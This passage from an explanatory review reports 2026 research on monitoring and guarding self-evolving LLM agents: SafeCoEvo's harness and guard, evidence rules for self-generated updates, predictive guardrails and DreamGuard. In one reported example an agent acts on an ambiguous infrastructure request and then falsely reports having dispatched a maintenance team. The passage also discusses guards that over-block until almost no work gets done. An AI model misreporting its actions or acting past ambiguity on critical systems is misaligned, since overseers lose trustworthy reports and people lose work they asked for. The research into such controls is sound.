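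*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates verdicts from outcomes. Its system surrounds an unchanging agent with two parts that learn, a harness and a guard. The harness consists of written instructions, memories, procedures and permission rules, which a language model revises after each task. The guard is a smaller model that judges individual events, and a training program updates it less often.

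The language model that revises the harness is instructed to treat official feedback as the truth about what happened. This feedback comes from an evaluator that judges whether the task ended safely and achieved its goal. The guard's verdicts count only as supporting evidence that may be wrong. The language model must not assume that a blocked action was dangerous or that the guard was too strict. If a wrong block makes a task fail, the feedback shows the failure even if nobody complains.

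Training also penalises the guard for both kinds of error. The guard is rewarded 0.5 for passing a safe event, penalised 0.5 for flagging one, and penalised more for passing an unsafe event. A guard that blocked everything would therefore lose reward on every safe event.

In one example, a user asked the agent to deal with power outages in a city's northern sector. The system listed only Sectors 1, 2 and 3. The agent noted that it didn't know which was the northern one, but it sent a maintenance team to Sector 1 anyway. A later check showed no team assigned there, yet the agent reported that it had sent one. The harness gained two memories from this, one to resolve such an ambiguity before changing critical infrastructure and one to report what the final check shows.

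Cheng and colleagues tested the system on a stream of 1,024 tasks, where it could learn only from earlier ones.

| System | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| Agent with an unchanging guard | 28.1% | 26.8% |
| Best competing system that learns | 24.1% | 63.9% |
| SafeCoEvo, only the harness learns | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| SafeCoEvo, harness and guard learn | 14.0% | 76.1% |

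On 200 new tasks in which the agent was attacked, learning reduced unsafe outcomes from 20% to zero and raised task completion from 2% to 88%. But on 100 new tasks about ordinary safety, unsafe outcomes rose from 17% to 23%, and completion fell from 73% to 68%. After the guard had trained on the full stream, both figures were about as good as before any learning. The six additional unsafe outcomes could be due to chance, but the tests provide no evidence that learning improved ordinary safety on new tasks.

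The updated guard also became slightly more cautious. On a separate benchmark, it recognised 75.5% of unsafe cases, up from 72.8%, and 88.4% of safe cases, down from 89.6%.

SafeCoEvo avoids training on its own verdicts because the benchmark supplies an evaluator for every task. A company deploying it would have to provide its own evaluator. If that evaluator missed a type of harm, both the harness and the guard would learn from its wrong verdicts.

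### Which evidence justifies an update

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, examines what can go wrong when an agent turns experience into something it will reuse. An update's success in one setting doesn't justify using it more widely. For example, "Send the claim history" may be right for one colleague who handles the claim but wrong as a rule for the whole office. According to Chen and colleagues, wider use is safe only if several conditions hold, including that the original limits still apply, the system has not discarded evidence against the update, and the update can be traced to its source.

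Chen and colleagues also warn that repeated selection can change the evidence available for later updates. If an agent keeps only the lessons that seemed to work, it may have fewer and fewer examples of those lessons failing. They present this as a possible way for an agent to drift and don't claim to have shown that it is common.

Using the same data to select an update and to confirm it makes the problem worse, and *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues against doing so. The rule with the best record may have it by chance, as may the route with the fewest falls. LiSA's counts have this weakness because the reports that suggest a rule are also counted as its first confirmations.

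A bad update can do lasting damage because the agent keeps using it. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) finds that average performance can improve while a few individual agents lose important abilities. Rejecting updates can also cause problems, because an obsolete rule may stay in force. Old evidence protects a good rule against a few wrong reports, but it also slows correction once the rule is out of date. For example, one rule in LiSA had 170 confirmations and 2 contradictions. If the company's policy changed and the program carried these counts forward, people would have to report more than 100 further mistakes before the rule's score fell below 0.55.

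An operator can restore an earlier version of the rules, but as *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* points out, this doesn't reverse what the agent has already done in the outside world.

### Does predicting harm improve an agent's choices?

Better harm estimates are useful only if they lead to better actions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, which studied guardrails that predict the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. The predictor was a language model, by default the same one that ran the agent. The researchers compared three arrangements.

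- **No predictions.** The agent chooses its actions alone.
- **Advisory predictions.** The agent may ask for a forecast and may ignore it.
- **Predictions that can block.** The guardrail checks proposed actions and sends back those it considers too risky. The agent revises them, and the guardrail checks again.

The table shows adherence to safety rules in office-style digital tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

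| Agent | No predictions | Advisory | Can block | Task completion, none → can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 |

Letting predictions block actions improved adherence for all four agents, but two of them completed noticeably less of their work. The agents also processed about six times as much text per task. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs that succeeded and were confirmed safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini, fell from 28% to 21% for GLM, and fell slightly for the other two.

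Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen without predictions three times as a baseline for different predictors, and its score ranged from 76.8 to 78.8. But advisory predictions lowered Qwen's score in all three comparisons, by 3.4 to 5.9 points, so that decline is probably real.

False reassurance may explain part of it. The agents asked for advice in 25% to 47% of the digital tasks and usually changed their action afterwards, but at most 20% of the recorded changes corrected a safety problem. In one case, an agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published something without further checks.

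### Weak forecasts and corrupted ones

Zhao and colleagues also checked the forecasts of seven models against recorded runs. Many models were accurate overall but missed a large share of the risky actions. This can easily happen when risky actions are rare. If 50 of 1,000 actions are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is 95% accurate but detects none of them. Several models detected even fewer risks when they forecast more than one action ahead, although the decline was not steady and one model stayed fairly stable.

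Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered by corrupting it. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's adherence rose by another 3.5 points, while its task completion fell by 10.5. So the safety improvement did not depend on a meaningful explanation. The predictions may still have helped, because four of the five corruptions kept the original verdict of risky or safe, which the guardrail could still use to block actions.

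The fifth corruption reversed the verdicts, so the guardrail tended to block safe actions and pass risky ones. Adherence rose to 90.1, the highest score of all, but task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, much like the robot hand that stopped moving to avoid dropping a pen. If a guardrail learned only from recorded violations, blocking actions in general could therefore look like good judgment.

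Better information about the next step did not solve the problem either. In another test, the guardrail ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and judged the actual result. Qwen's adherence was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions. Even when the guardrail judges an action correctly, the agent may not take that judgment into account later in the task.

The predictors in this study were fixed, so they did not learn from the actions they allowed or blocked. The study therefore shows how agents use harm estimates, but not what happens when those estimates also affect the next round of training data.

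### A predictor trained to recognise danger

In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) report better results with a small network trained specifically to recognise danger. The network keeps a compact summary of everything the agent has done and predicts how a proposed action would change that summary. From this prediction it calculates two scores, one for immediate danger and one for risk that builds up over several steps. Risk can build up, for example, when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to another folder and later creates a public link to that folder. Each step can look routine, but together they expose the file. DreamGuard blocks an action when the immediate danger is high, holds it when risk has built up, and otherwise lets it pass.

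Lin and colleagues set the thresholds with the same conformal method that was used to set the self-driving car's safety distance. They take the highest score from each safe run and set the threshold so that only a chosen fraction of those runs would trigger an alarm.

On new runs from its training benchmark, DreamGuard intervened in 96.3% of the unsafe runs, always before the first dangerous action, and in 3.7% of the safe ones. These percentages match 26 of 27 unsafe runs and 1 of 27 safe ones. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 19%. On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, it caught 74% to 77% of the unsafe runs, with false-alarm rates of 10%, 14% and 29%. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, its safety rate was 72.9% and it preserved 90.4% of the agent's usefulness, the best combination among the guardrails compared. Each check took about 25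 milliseconds, while some guardrails based on language models took several seconds.

These results are consistent with those of Zhao and colleagues, whose predictors also improved adherence in digital tasks when they could block actions. DreamGuard also learned from examples in which people had checked which steps were dangerous. Without that part of its training, the share of unsafe runs in which it intervened before the first dangerous action fell from 35% to 10% on one benchmark. Predicting what happens next was not enough to identify danger reliably, just as a robot's uncertainty about its next position predicted danger poorly.

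DreamGuard also learned from a fixed set of labelled runs rather than from its own deployment. Those runs included the dangerous steps that a guardrail would have stopped, so its training data did not have the one-sided gap. Lin and colleagues suggest that recalibrating the thresholds on data from a new workplace could help, which makes sense given the 29% false-alarm rate.

But if the operator recalibrated using only the runs that the guardrail allowed to finish, the guardrail would stop more safe runs each time. Suppose the first threshold stops 10% of safe runs. The safe runs with the highest scores are then missing from the calibration data, so the second threshold is lower. It stops 10% of the remaining safe runs as well, or 19% in total. The fifth threshold stops 41% of safe runs, even though each calibration seems to show a false-alarm rate of 10%. The operator can prevent this by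 having people review the stopped runs and returning the safe ones to the calibration data. Those runs also need scores for the steps the agent never took, which could come, for example, from a test copy of the system.
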